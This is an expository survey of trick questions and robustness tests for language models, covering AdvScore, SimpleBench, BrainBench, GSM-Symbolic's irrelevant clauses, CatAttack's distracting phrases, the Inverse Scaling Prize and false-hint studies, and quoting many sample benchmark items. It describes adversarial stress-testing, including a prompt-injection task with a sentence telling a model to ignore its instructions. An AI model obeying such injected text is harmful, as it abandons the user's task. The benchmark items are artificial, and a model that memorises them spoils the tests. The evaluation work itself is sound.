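A low model score alone is not enough to show that a question is a good trick question, since people might fail it as well. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure called AdvScore, which is positive only if people do better than models. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each respondent and the difficulty of each question together:

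P(right answer) = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here β is the respondent's skill and θ is the question's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when skill and difficulty are equal. The term γ is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with skill.

This helps to separate hard questions from bad ones. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean the US state or the country, so a respondent who says Atlanta may be marked wrong if the answer key lists Tbilisi. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard but clear. The same share of people might get each one right, but knowing more helps only with the clear question, so only that one has a high γ.

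Each question's AdvScore is then

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The main term, μ, is the estimated chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of one's own group. The penalty δ grows when the most skilled people differ in their chances of success, which may be a sign that the question is ambiguous. The bonus κ, between 0 and 1, is higher for questions that separate strong respondents from weak ones. If a skilled person has an 80% chance and a skilled model a 50% chance, with δ at 0.1 and κ at 0.9, the score is 0.3 / 1.1 × 1.9, or about 0.52. If a better model raises the skilled model's chance to 90%, μ becomes −0.1 and the score turns negative.

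Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four collections, using human answers and ten models up to GPT-4 and Llama 3:

| Collection | μ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | −0.21 |

Bamboogle consists of two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the second-largest US state by area?" Its makers meant it to be hard for models, but by 2022 models outperformed people on it. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020 and then fell sharply. AdvQA's score fell least, but Sung and colleagues built the dataset themselves and rewarded its writers according to AdvScore, so its first place is partly a result of selection. None of the models tested is recent, and AdvQA's score may have fallen further since.

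The formula gives each question a single difficulty, θ, for both people and models, so as long as γ is positive, the group with the higher representative skill comes out ahead on every question. AdvScore can therefore show that people outperform models on a whole collection, but it is less suited to finding the questions that fool models but not people.

### SimpleBench

People outscored models for much longer on SimpleBench, a newer collection, than on Bamboogle, though their lead has nearly or entirely gone. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with outright trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, its makers wanted questions that were fairly easy for people but still hard for the models of the time.

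They succeeded in 2024, when the August version of GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about what guessing would give with six options, and o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the SimpleBench leaderboard with 76.4%, 14 points ahead of the next model. Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter that tracks AI leaderboards, recorded Claude Fable taking the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 79.6%.

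The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%. The project's own page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, names Claude Fable as the top model and states that no tested model has matched people. But *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser maker Tabbit, describes a leaderboard snapshot from 8 September 2026 in which Claude Fable 5.1 (86.6%) and GPT-6 Astra Pro (86.5%) both exceed the baseline. Tabbit marks these figures as unverified, so they are weaker evidence than the project's page.

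Either way, the human baseline is too imprecise to show whether people or the best models score higher. It comes from nine people, and Tabbit reports that each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if we treat those answers as independent, the margin of error is about 5 points, which puts the human average between about 79% and 89%. Both 81.9% and 86.6% fall within that range, so the best models now do about as well on SimpleBench as this small group. The nine people were also native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they don't represent the public.

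The conditions differed slightly for people and models. In the 2025 evaluation, models received a prompt to reason step by step and choose the most realistic answer, which is a useful hint when a calculation leads to an absurd result. However, a prompt written specially for the test brought only slight further gains, so wording alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 18% to over 80%.

### BrainBench

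Models can still fail questions that their writer considers trivial. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) wrote 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around a particular shortcut. In one, a rental car has to go back to an agency across the street, and the question is whether to walk or drive. Walking suits the distance but leaves the car behind. The idea came from a car wash question that had spread online.

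Tang tested eight models, four from Anthropic's Claude family and four from OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, followed by the other Claude models. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, and GPT-4o only 39.7%. Questions that depend on an object being physically present, like the one about the rental car, were among the hardest. The models averaged 40% on them, and GPT-4o got none right. Tang ran the tests before Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra were released, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

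There were three questions that no model ever got right. Tang treats them as blind spots that the models share, but there is no formal human baseline to show that people would do better. A question that every model fails might have a wrong answer key or rest on an assumption that a sensible reader would not make.

Some of the published examples are open to this doubt. One asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. The expected answer is to call, because googling needs the internet, but many people would use their phone's mobile data. Another asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres away with a boat that needs repair. The expected answer is to sail, which is poor advice if the boat is leaking. A few volunteers could have shown whether people agree with these answers. Without that check, the 20% of answers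 that the best model got wrong can't all be counted as failures of common sense.

Tang also reports that longer thinking sometimes lowers accuracy. Extended thinking raised overall accuracy by about 3 points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on one category of physics questions by 26.7 points. This drop is weak evidence of a general tendency to overthink, because it amounts to four extra errors on five questions. *BrainBench* describes ten runs per question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model, which means three runs. The scores fit three runs. Each category then has 15 responses, and a drop of 26.7 points is exactly four of them, a figure that ten runs could not produce.

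### False premises

Some trick questions have no direct answer because they assume something untrue. For example, "Why shouldn't you sit close to the television?" assumes that sitting there does harm. A good reply rejects the assumption, but the largest GPT-3 model accepted it and warned about damage to the eyes. Nonsense questions, such as "How many litres of Tuesday fit in a bathtub?", have no meaning, and the only sensible response is to point that out.

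BrainBench has five questions with an embedded false premise, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking got every one right on every run. This is encouraging, but five questions are few, and because all five premises are false, a model that objected to every question would also get full marks. Testers need matching questions with true premises to detect such a model, much like the altered versions in *The Riddle Riddle*.

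A related weakness is answering when one doesn't know. In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 28 model configurations about 6,000 original riddles and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Among the responses scored by simple rules or native speakers, only 0.8% said the model didn't know, while 24.2% were made up or irrelevant. No model said it didn't know more than 3.81% of the time. These riddles do have answers, so they don't test false premises, but a model that rarely says it doesn't know may also fail to say that a question can't be answered.

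Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 79.4% of the riddles overall, but no model solved more than 22% of those in Lumasaba, a language of Uganda, or Mongondow, a language of Indonesia. Native speakers other than its writer checked each riddle. Of 76 writers surveyed, 46.1% had tried their riddles on AI tools to judge the difficulty, so writers probably selected some riddles here too because models got them wrong, though they didn't target any single model.

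### Few records of how people go wrong

Whether a model's errors look human on these collections depends heavily on what the writers were looking for. Lin and colleagues looked for human misconceptions, so a model that fails TruthfulQA tends to sound like a misinformed person. A model that fails BrainBench seems unlike any person, because Tang looked for questions that any adult could answer in seconds.

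Researchers need many wrong human answers to find out whether people make the same mistakes as models, and these collections provide few that are useful. The one person who took TruthfulQA gave about 15 false answers. The nine people who took SimpleBench gave about 37 wrong answers in total across more than 200 questions, so most questions have no human error to compare with a model's. BrainBench includes no wrong human answers. CommonsenseQA 2.0 had thousands of players, but a yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so any two respondents who get it wrong will give the same answer. AdvScore uses many human responses but records only whether each was right.

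Nguyen and colleagues collected wrong answers in detail, but from models rather than people. One German riddle asks for the name of the "German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so this means 9 November, the date of several turning points in German history. The answer is *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate". Some models understandably named the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another named the Reichstag fire, which happened in February. Nobody recorded what Germans say when they get the riddle wrong, so we can't tell whether the first error is more human-like than the second.

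Even with such a record, sorting the errors would be difficult. When two native speakers independently judged the same model answers, they agreed well on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.80. They agreed much less on the type of response, with a kappa of 0.41 even after partial credit for similar types. They often disagreed about whether a wrong answer was made up or named the wrong thing of the right kind. A researcher who reads errors to decide whether they are human-like faces the same problem, which is a reason to compare a model's answers directly with the ones people gave.

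## Familiar problems with altered details or distracting text

An altered problem has an original to compare it with, unlike most trick questions. If a model can solve the original and only one thing has changed, that change must have caused any drop in accuracy.

Some changes to a familiar problem, such as a new name or an irrelevant sentence, should not change the correct answer. Other changes do, and a model that still gives the old answer is probably working from memory. Much of the disagreement over these studies is about whether the researchers changed only one thing. For example, new numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and an added sentence can make the question ambiguous.

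### Sentences that shouldn't matter

Most of these studies use GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) created GSM-IC by writing many versions of 100 of these problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added.

In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The answer is $48, for six bars. The altered version adds that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. OpenAI's Codex solved the original but answered the altered version with $96, $192 or $960, depending on how the prompt told it to set out its working. It got $960 by applying the ten months to the soap. It got $96 by multiplying $8 by 12, without using the ten, so a distracting sentence can cause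 an error even when the model doesn't use the number in it.

With step-by-step reasoning, Codex solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with an added sentence. It solved every sampled version of only 6 of the 100 problems. This low figure partly reflects the number of versions, about 40 per problem. A model that erred at random on one version in twenty would get all 40 right only 13% of the time. The 95% is also a little high, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. It may include some lucky successes that any rewording would have undone.

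Codex scored 63.1% when the distracting sentence was on the same topic as the problem and 80.7% when it was unrelated, such as a remark about someone's shoe size. Telling it that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its overall score from 72.4% to 77.8%. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1%. At least one of the 20 was right for 99.7% of the problems, so Codex could solve nearly all of them, though not reliably.

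In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems from diagrams of how the quantities depend on each other, which let them control the distractors precisely. Irrelevant material affected both the steps that models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors improved performance, even on problems unlike those in the training set.

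### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, filled each with new names and numbers 50 times, and tested 25 models on the results. The method for solving each problem stays the same, so a model that understands it should do equally well. But most models did worse than on the originals. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9B, a small model from Google, fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did.

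Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesized that the models could not do genuine logical reasoning and were imitating solutions they had seen. This became one of the best-known claims about the limits of language models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had tested whether the 50 new scores differed from the score on the original questions, treating the original score as exact. The first objection, from Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, was that this score is itself an estimate from only 100 questions. For a model that scores 87%, the usual margin of error on 100 questions is about 7 points, nearly as large as Gemma2-9B's drop. After allowing for this error, Ivanova and colleagues found that several of the reported effects were not statistically significant.

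Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant on those assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a simple problem will solve it every time, whatever names appear in it, so there should be no random variation to allow for. This fairly describes an ideal reasoner, but a model can fall short of that ideal on both old and new problems. Unless the new ones are harder for it, there is no sign that it memorized the originals.

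Their table of results also looks unreliable in places. For five pairs of models, it lists the same GSM-Symbolic score and spread, to the last decimal, for the basic and instruction-tuned versions. If its entry is right, the basic Llama3-8b scored almost 14 points higher on the new problems than on the originals.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the openly available models again. For each one they fitted a model of this form:

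log-odds of a right answer = a + b × V + u

V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version, so b measures the effect of the new names and numbers. The term u accounts for the difficulty of each template, since 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. By this test, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change.

A model whose result wasn't significant may still have been affected, since 100 originals are too few to detect a small drop. If no model were affected, we would expect about one significant result in 20, not eight. The new versions made some models perform worse, but the evidence doesn't support a claim about language models in general.

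Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contained larger numbers. They added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem, so that 44 and 58 give a total of 3.4, and 440 and 580 give 5.4. After they controlled for this total, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic errors did not cause the drop, and had some evidence from checking the equations in Gemma2-9B's solutions, of which 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. With four equations in a problem, that difference would account for only about 2 points of the drop of almost 8.

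The models in this dispute are old and mostly small, and even in 2024 the strongest ones lost almost no accuracy. Changing the numbers may still lower accuracy in languages with little training text. MGSM-Pro applies the same method in nine languages, and its abstract reports large drops in many of the languages with little training text.

### The smaller kiwis

Accuracy fell much further when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that looks relevant but isn't. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

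Sunday's harvest is 2 × 44 = 88, and small kiwis are still kiwis, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both worked out the 88 correctly, then took away the five small ones and answered 185. The same thing happened across the whole set of problems:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
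| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

These drops are far too large for the statistical objection to explain. A more serious objection is that the clauses may not have been irrelevant. There seems little reason to mention the small kiwis unless they were meant to be left out of the count, and a schoolchild might well reason the same way.

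*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, supports this objection with an experiment from March 2026. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their irrelevant clauses, so the experiment used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6, which gave 945 usable problems. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant and passed only 117. One rejected clause said that a review had confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could change his score. One that passed said that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls.

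On the full set, the drop was about as large as in 2024. On the 117 approved problems, it was between 0 and 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, none of them distinguishable from zero. With so few problems, the test could have missed a real drop of 3 or 4 points, but not one of 30 points.

The post's experiment is evidence that the original test was flawed, not that models have since improved. GPT-4o, which had lost 32 points in 2024, did as well on the approved problems as the newer models did, so the choice of clauses made the difference. The post instead concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models.

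Having a language model pick the clauses also risks circularity. If models tend to judge clauses relevant when a careful person would not, GPT-5.5 will have rejected the clauses that mislead other models. The two judge models often disagreed, with Claude Opus passing 36% of the clauses and GPT-5.5 only 12%, although the drops were negligible with either selection. A panel of people would be a better judge.

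Some errors from 2024 can't be explained by ambiguity either. In another of the problems, Liam buys school supplies, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The total at current prices is $291. o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90, which is what Liam would have paid a year earlier.

### Cats

CatAttack, an automated search for distracting phrases, largely avoids this objection because the sleeping habits of cats are obviously irrelevant to a mathematics problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) ran the search on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tried the most effective texts on stronger reasoning models. GPT-4o wrote the candidate phrases and a third model judged the results, according to The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*.

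The abstract of *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* reports that the distracting texts made a wrong answer over 300% more likely, and that the remark about cats alone more than doubled the likelihood of an error. Taken literally, a 300% increase means four times as many errors, but The Decoder reports a tripling.

Either way, these figures are relative, so it is hard to tell from them how much accuracy a model lost. If a model normally gets 2% of problems wrong, tripling its errors reduces its accuracy from 98% to 94%, so a strong model can have a large multiple and still be right almost every time. Codex's errors on GSM-IC, by contrast, rose from 5% to 27.6%, more than a fivefold increase and a loss of over 22 points. The multiple matters most to someone who relies on the model for thousands of answers, or who fears that another person will add distracting text on purpose.

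### Changes that alter the answer

In a standard test of whether someone can reason about other people's beliefs, a bag full of popcorn has a label that says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label, so she will believe that the bag contains chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag was full of chocolate.

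Fodor describes a similar study in which GPT-4 scored nearly 100% on some variants of such false-belief tasks and zero on two of the five. An average would have hidden both results.

*Alice in Wonderland*, a 2024 paper by Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues, tested models on a short problem about siblings. "Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too, but many models of the time answered two. Their accuracy also varied widely when only the numbers changed. This is odd if the difficulty lies in remembering to count Alice, because every version requires that step.

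RoR-Bench, from 2025, consists of primary-school problems in which changing a phrase alters what the solver has to do. Even reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1 were much less accurate on the altered versions. Malek and colleagues likewise wrote easy versions of famous puzzles, which they call "unpuzzles".

A model can make these errors by reciting a known solution. Most of the words in an altered puzzle match the famous original, so the model will most likely begin with the original's solution. That opening then becomes part of the text the model is continuing, which makes the rest of the original's solution even more likely.

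The proof for the chameleon puzzle, for instance, starts from the fact that the three counts leave different remainders when divided by three. In the easy version two of the counts are equal, so this first step is false and the rest of the proof doesn't follow. A model that repeats the proof anyway will wrongly conclude that the chameleons can never all be the same colour.

Models may reproduce a memorized method as well as a memorized answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect this happened in the kiwi problem, because many problems in the training data probably do call for subtraction after a similar remark. They also noticed that models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

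The best evidence for recitation is that models did better when Malek and colleagues retold the easy puzzles in an unfamiliar setting. Without a retold version, it is unclear whether GPT-3.5 recited the standard answer about Sam or failed to work out that people can see through transparent plastic.

Models of 2026 still make these errors. Nine recent models, tested without extended thinking, scored 34 points lower on Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles than on the originals. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, lost at most 2 points to the approved irrelevant clauses in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. It evidently has much more trouble with a famous text whose answer has changed than with an irrelevant remark in an ordinary math problem.

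### Faults in the reasoning itself

A recited first step need not ruin the answer if the model checks it. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested how well 13 models recover from a bad start. They gave each model a GSM8K problem with the beginning of a solution, planted a fault in that beginning, and asked the model to finish. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of fault. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a sound beginning:

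| Fault | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | −18.0 | −58 | −25 | −7 |
| Changed units | −8.6 | −33 | −20 | −8 |
| False claim about what the problem's author thinks | −2.8 | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| Irrelevant remarks | −0.4 | −6 | −4 | 0 |

In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and then gives away half. The planted solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Given a similar mistake in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash labeled it a typo and corrected it. Overall, wrong arithmetic did not reduce the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5, while two of the smallest models lost more than half their accuracy.

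The figures for changed units are less informative. Aravindan and Kejriwal point out that many of the questions don't specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds instead of minutes may be marked wrong.

The last row also doesn't show that models have learned to ignore distractions. In the published example, the irrelevant remarks surround a complete and correct solution, including the final answer, which the model only has to copy. The false claims about the author's opinion likewise come straight after the correct equation. Even so, one such claim led Ministral 8B to a wrong answer. The problem was about someone who adds five squats a day, and the claim was that 40 + 5 = 4. The model treated the daily increase as itself growing by five and answered 60 instead of 45, though it didn't adopt the false sum.

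These tests measure whether a model accepts a partial solution written by someone else. Accepting it can be reasonable when the instruction is to finish the work, and a model may accept steps it wrote itself more or less readily.

### Would people do the same?

Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect a change of names to affect a schoolchild who understands mathematics. They may be right, but they tested no schoolchildren. They acknowledge that people's results vary too, and believe that the variation is extremely small on such easy problems, but they did not measure it. Shi and colleagues did not give their problems to people either, but they cite psychological studies from 1979 to 2002 in which irrelevant information made some children, and even adults, worse at solving problems. A drop in accuracy after an irrelevant sentence therefore does not by itself show that a model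 errs differently from people, though we don't know whether people would lose 2 points on these problems or 20.

People's answers can change when they logically shouldn't, for example when the premises of a tempting fallacy are reversed. But probably few people would get a sum wrong because of a remark about cats, unless they took it for a hint.

We do have a human result for changes that alter the answer. The adults who answered the riddles of Fascendini and colleagues did better on the altered versions. But hardly any of them knew the originals, so few had a memorized answer to recite. The models had memorized many of the riddles, so they should be compared with people who know the originals well.

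In experiments published in 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they could get 100 units by filling the largest jar, pouring off 21, and then pouring off 3 twice. Luchins gave them several problems that all needed this method, then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked for 20. The same method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much quicker to fill the first jar and pour off 3. Most participants still used the long method, while people who had not practised it usually saw the short one. This tendency to keep using a practised method is called the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

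Another of his problems is closer to an altered puzzle, because the practised method no longer works. The task is to get 25 units using jars of 28, 76 and 3. The practised method gives 42, and the answer is 28 − 3. Many of the practised participants failed to solve this problem, although it is one of the easiest in the series.

After a few minutes of practice, people can become stuck on a familiar method and miss a solution that a beginner would see. Some of Luchins's participants wrote "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, and more of them found the short method. The advice resembles the instruction to ignore irrelevant information, which helped Codex somewhat on GSM-IC.

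The comparison with Luchins's participants is imperfect because they persisted with a method they had just used several times in a row, whereas a model reproduces a text from its training without such recent practice. People who tried the old method on the last problem could also see that it gave 42 instead of 25, so they tended to get stuck without an answer, while a model that reproduces the wrong proof usually presents its conclusion as correct. A closer comparison would be to have people memorize the 30 riddles, wait a few weeks, and then give them the altered versions.

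## How robustness changes with model size and thinking time

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of the altered riddles in *The Riddle Riddle* and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35%, but this comparison doesn't show how size affects robustness. Google and Anthropic have not said how large these models are, and they trained them on different data with different methods, which could also explain the gap.

Comparing models within one family avoids most of this problem. A developer trains a family's models on the same or similar data in much the same way, so a difference in robustness between them is more likely to come from size. Pythia, a family built for research, makes the effect of size unusually easy to isolate, because its ten models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public collection of text. Size is harder to isolate in other families, such as Mistral's, where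 the 7B model and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B also differ in architecture.

A "larger" model can be one with more parameters or one that took more computation to train. DeepMind's Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the company's Gopher, but took slightly more computation to train because it was trained on more text. Researchers therefore often rank models by training compute instead of parameters.

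### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger models did worse on TruthfulQA partly because they were better at reproducing popular myths. In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, offered up to $250,000 for more tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the submissions.

Entrants submitted at least 300 questions, along with results from GPT-3 models of different sizes. The organizers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so an entry that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3 would fail. They also paid people to answer a sample of each winning task, who agreed with the intended answers 98% to 100% of the time. Of 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. None won a second prize or the grand prize, mostly because the entries didn't show convincingly that such failures would matter in real use.

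McKenzie and colleagues sort the winning tasks by four possible causes. One cause, which they call a strong prior, covers four tasks in which what the model has memorized conflicts with the prompt. Memo Trap asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending, "fonder". Resisting Correction asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including its typo, which larger models tended to correct. Redefine redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. In Prompt Injection, the model has to copy or capitalize sentences without obeying them, and one sentence tells it to ignore its instructions and list the seven dwarves. Larger models have learned the usual text more firmly, so it is harder for an unusual instruction to override it.

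"Inverse Scaling: When Bigger Isn't Better" attributes only one prize-winning task, Modus Tollens, to unwanted imitation of human text. One question states that if John has a pet, then he has a dog, and that he doesn't have a dog. It follows that he has no pet, but many larger models answered that this doesn't follow. People often get such arguments wrong too, so the training text may contain many examples of the mistake.

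Four other tasks contain a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. NeQA inserts "not" into ordinary questions, such as what a beagle is not a type of, where the tempting wrong answer is "dog". Sig Figs asks the model to round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits, which gives 94000, and the wrong option is the number rounded to two decimal places. Pattern Match Suppression asks for a sequence of alternating symbols with an unexpected ending, and the wrong answer keeps alternating. In Into the Unknown, Eric has all the ingredients for fish tacos but makes grilled fish instead, and the model has to choose the fact that would help explain why. The right answer is that a guest has a gluten allergy. The wrong answer, that he wasn't missing any ingredients, only repeats the story.

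The last two tasks start with solved examples that are correct but misleading. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. On average the bet loses $46.70, so taking it was a mistake, even though the person happened to win. But in all the solved examples, good bets won and bad bets lost, so a model can learn to judge the bet by its result. Repetitive Algebra gives nine solved equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a new equation whose answer is 39. Some larger models copied the most recent answer, 35.

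These four causes are hypotheses, and the contest was not designed to test them. It also can't measure how common inverse scaling is, since entrants had to find tasks that display it. Inverse scaling doesn't show that larger models err more like people, either. The people who checked the tasks had little trouble with any of them, and the organizers attributed inverse scaling to copying human mistakes only for Modus Tollens.

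Most of the tasks offer two options and score the model by which one it rates as more probable, so a small model that doesn't understand the question will score about 50%, the same as guessing. A larger model that understands just enough to fall for the lure can score close to zero. Much of the decline is therefore a change from guessing to being consistently wrong.

A model can also become more accurate and less robust at the same time. McKenzie and colleagues cite tests in which larger versions of Codex wrote correct code more often even when the prompt contained subtle bugs, but improved more on prompts without bugs, so the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of prompt widened.

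### Trends that turn upward

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tried the eleven tasks on PaLM, a Google family with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Training the largest took about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. On four it fell overall, and on one it rose throughout. McKenzie and colleagues later added results from GPT-4 for some of the tasks:

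| Task | Proposed cause | Trend in PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Strong prior | U-shaped, largest below smallest | Below chance |
| Resisting Correction | Strong prior | U-shaped, largest below smallest | Not reported |
| Redefine | Strong prior | Inverse | Not reported |
| Prompt Injection | Strong prior | Inverse | Not reported |
| Modus Tollens | Unwanted imitation | U-shaped, largest below smallest | Nearly perfect |
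| NeQA | Distractor task | U-shaped, largest below smallest | Not reported |
| Sig Figs | Distractor task | Strongly U-shaped | Not reported |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Distractor task | Inverse | Mixed |
| Into the Unknown | Distractor task | Inverse | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Misleading examples | Strongly U-shaped | Perfect |
| Repetitive Algebra | Misleading examples | Rising | Nearly perfect |

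Wei and colleagues suggest that a U-shape appears because a distractor task is easier than the real one. On the beagle question, a small model can't handle the format and guesses. A medium-sized model identifies a beagle as a dog and gives that answer, and a large one also accounts for the "not". Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

Recovery was often incomplete, with the largest PaLM model still doing worse than the smallest on four of the six U-shaped tasks. Only four sizes were tested, so the upturn may depend on a single model's results. GPT-4's results are better, but it may differ from the GPT-3 models in more than size, and it did worse on Memo Trap than all of them. Larger models will probably learn to account for a "not" eventually, but it is less clear that they will stop preferring famous sentences, since further training on ordinary text reinforces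 them.

Wei and colleagues also found that a different prompt could change the trend. When they put one solved example before the question, the four tasks that had still shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, PaLM models of every size answered almost every Modus Tollens question correctly, and performance on NeQA and Into the Unknown improved steadily with size. On Memo Trap, reasoning helped all but the smallest model, but the largest scored slightly below the second largest.

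PaLM and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and a current model may have trained on the contest's published questions. The closest recent test of a strong prior is the altered riddles, which some 2026 models still got wrong when they ran without extended thinking.

### False hints

In *Redefine*, the prompt is right and the model's memory is wrong. *Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) tested the opposite case by adding a short false hint to multiple-choice questions from standard benchmarks. The hint named a wrong option as the correct answer. The study compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, without step-by-step reasoning, and took the option each model rated most probable as its answer.

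In every family, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy on average. The table shows this for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It also includes LogiQA2, a logic test that appears in the paper's appendix but not in its list of benchmarks. I calculated only the share lost, which is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy.

| Model | MMLU | With false hint | Share lost | LogiQA2 | With false hint | Share lost |
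|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 14% | 79% | 55% | 29% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 58% | 29% | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 2% | 95% | 36% | 9% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 18% | 64% | 52% | 4% | 92% |
| Phi-3 mini | 70% | 28% | 60% | 57% | 39% | 32% |
| Phi-3 medium | 76% | 41% | 46% | 63% | 35% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 25% | 58% | 52% | 20% | 62% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 68% | 35% | 49% | 59% | 19% | 68% |

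On LogiQA2 the larger model lost a greater share in all four families, so the advantage of size depends on the test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the hint cut every model's accuracy to 4% or less. Without the hint, the models scored only 24% to 42%, and guessing gives 25%. A model that can't answer a question on its own has little basis for rejecting a hint. A person in the same position might well accept it too, but Samsami and colleagues did not test people.

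They checked whether larger models simply ignore hints. All the models scored close to 100% on most of the benchmarks when the hint was true. Larger models, except in the Gemma family, were also generally better at following an instruction to choose a wrong answer. This second check partly measures knowledge, because a model must be able to identify the right answer to avoid it reliably.

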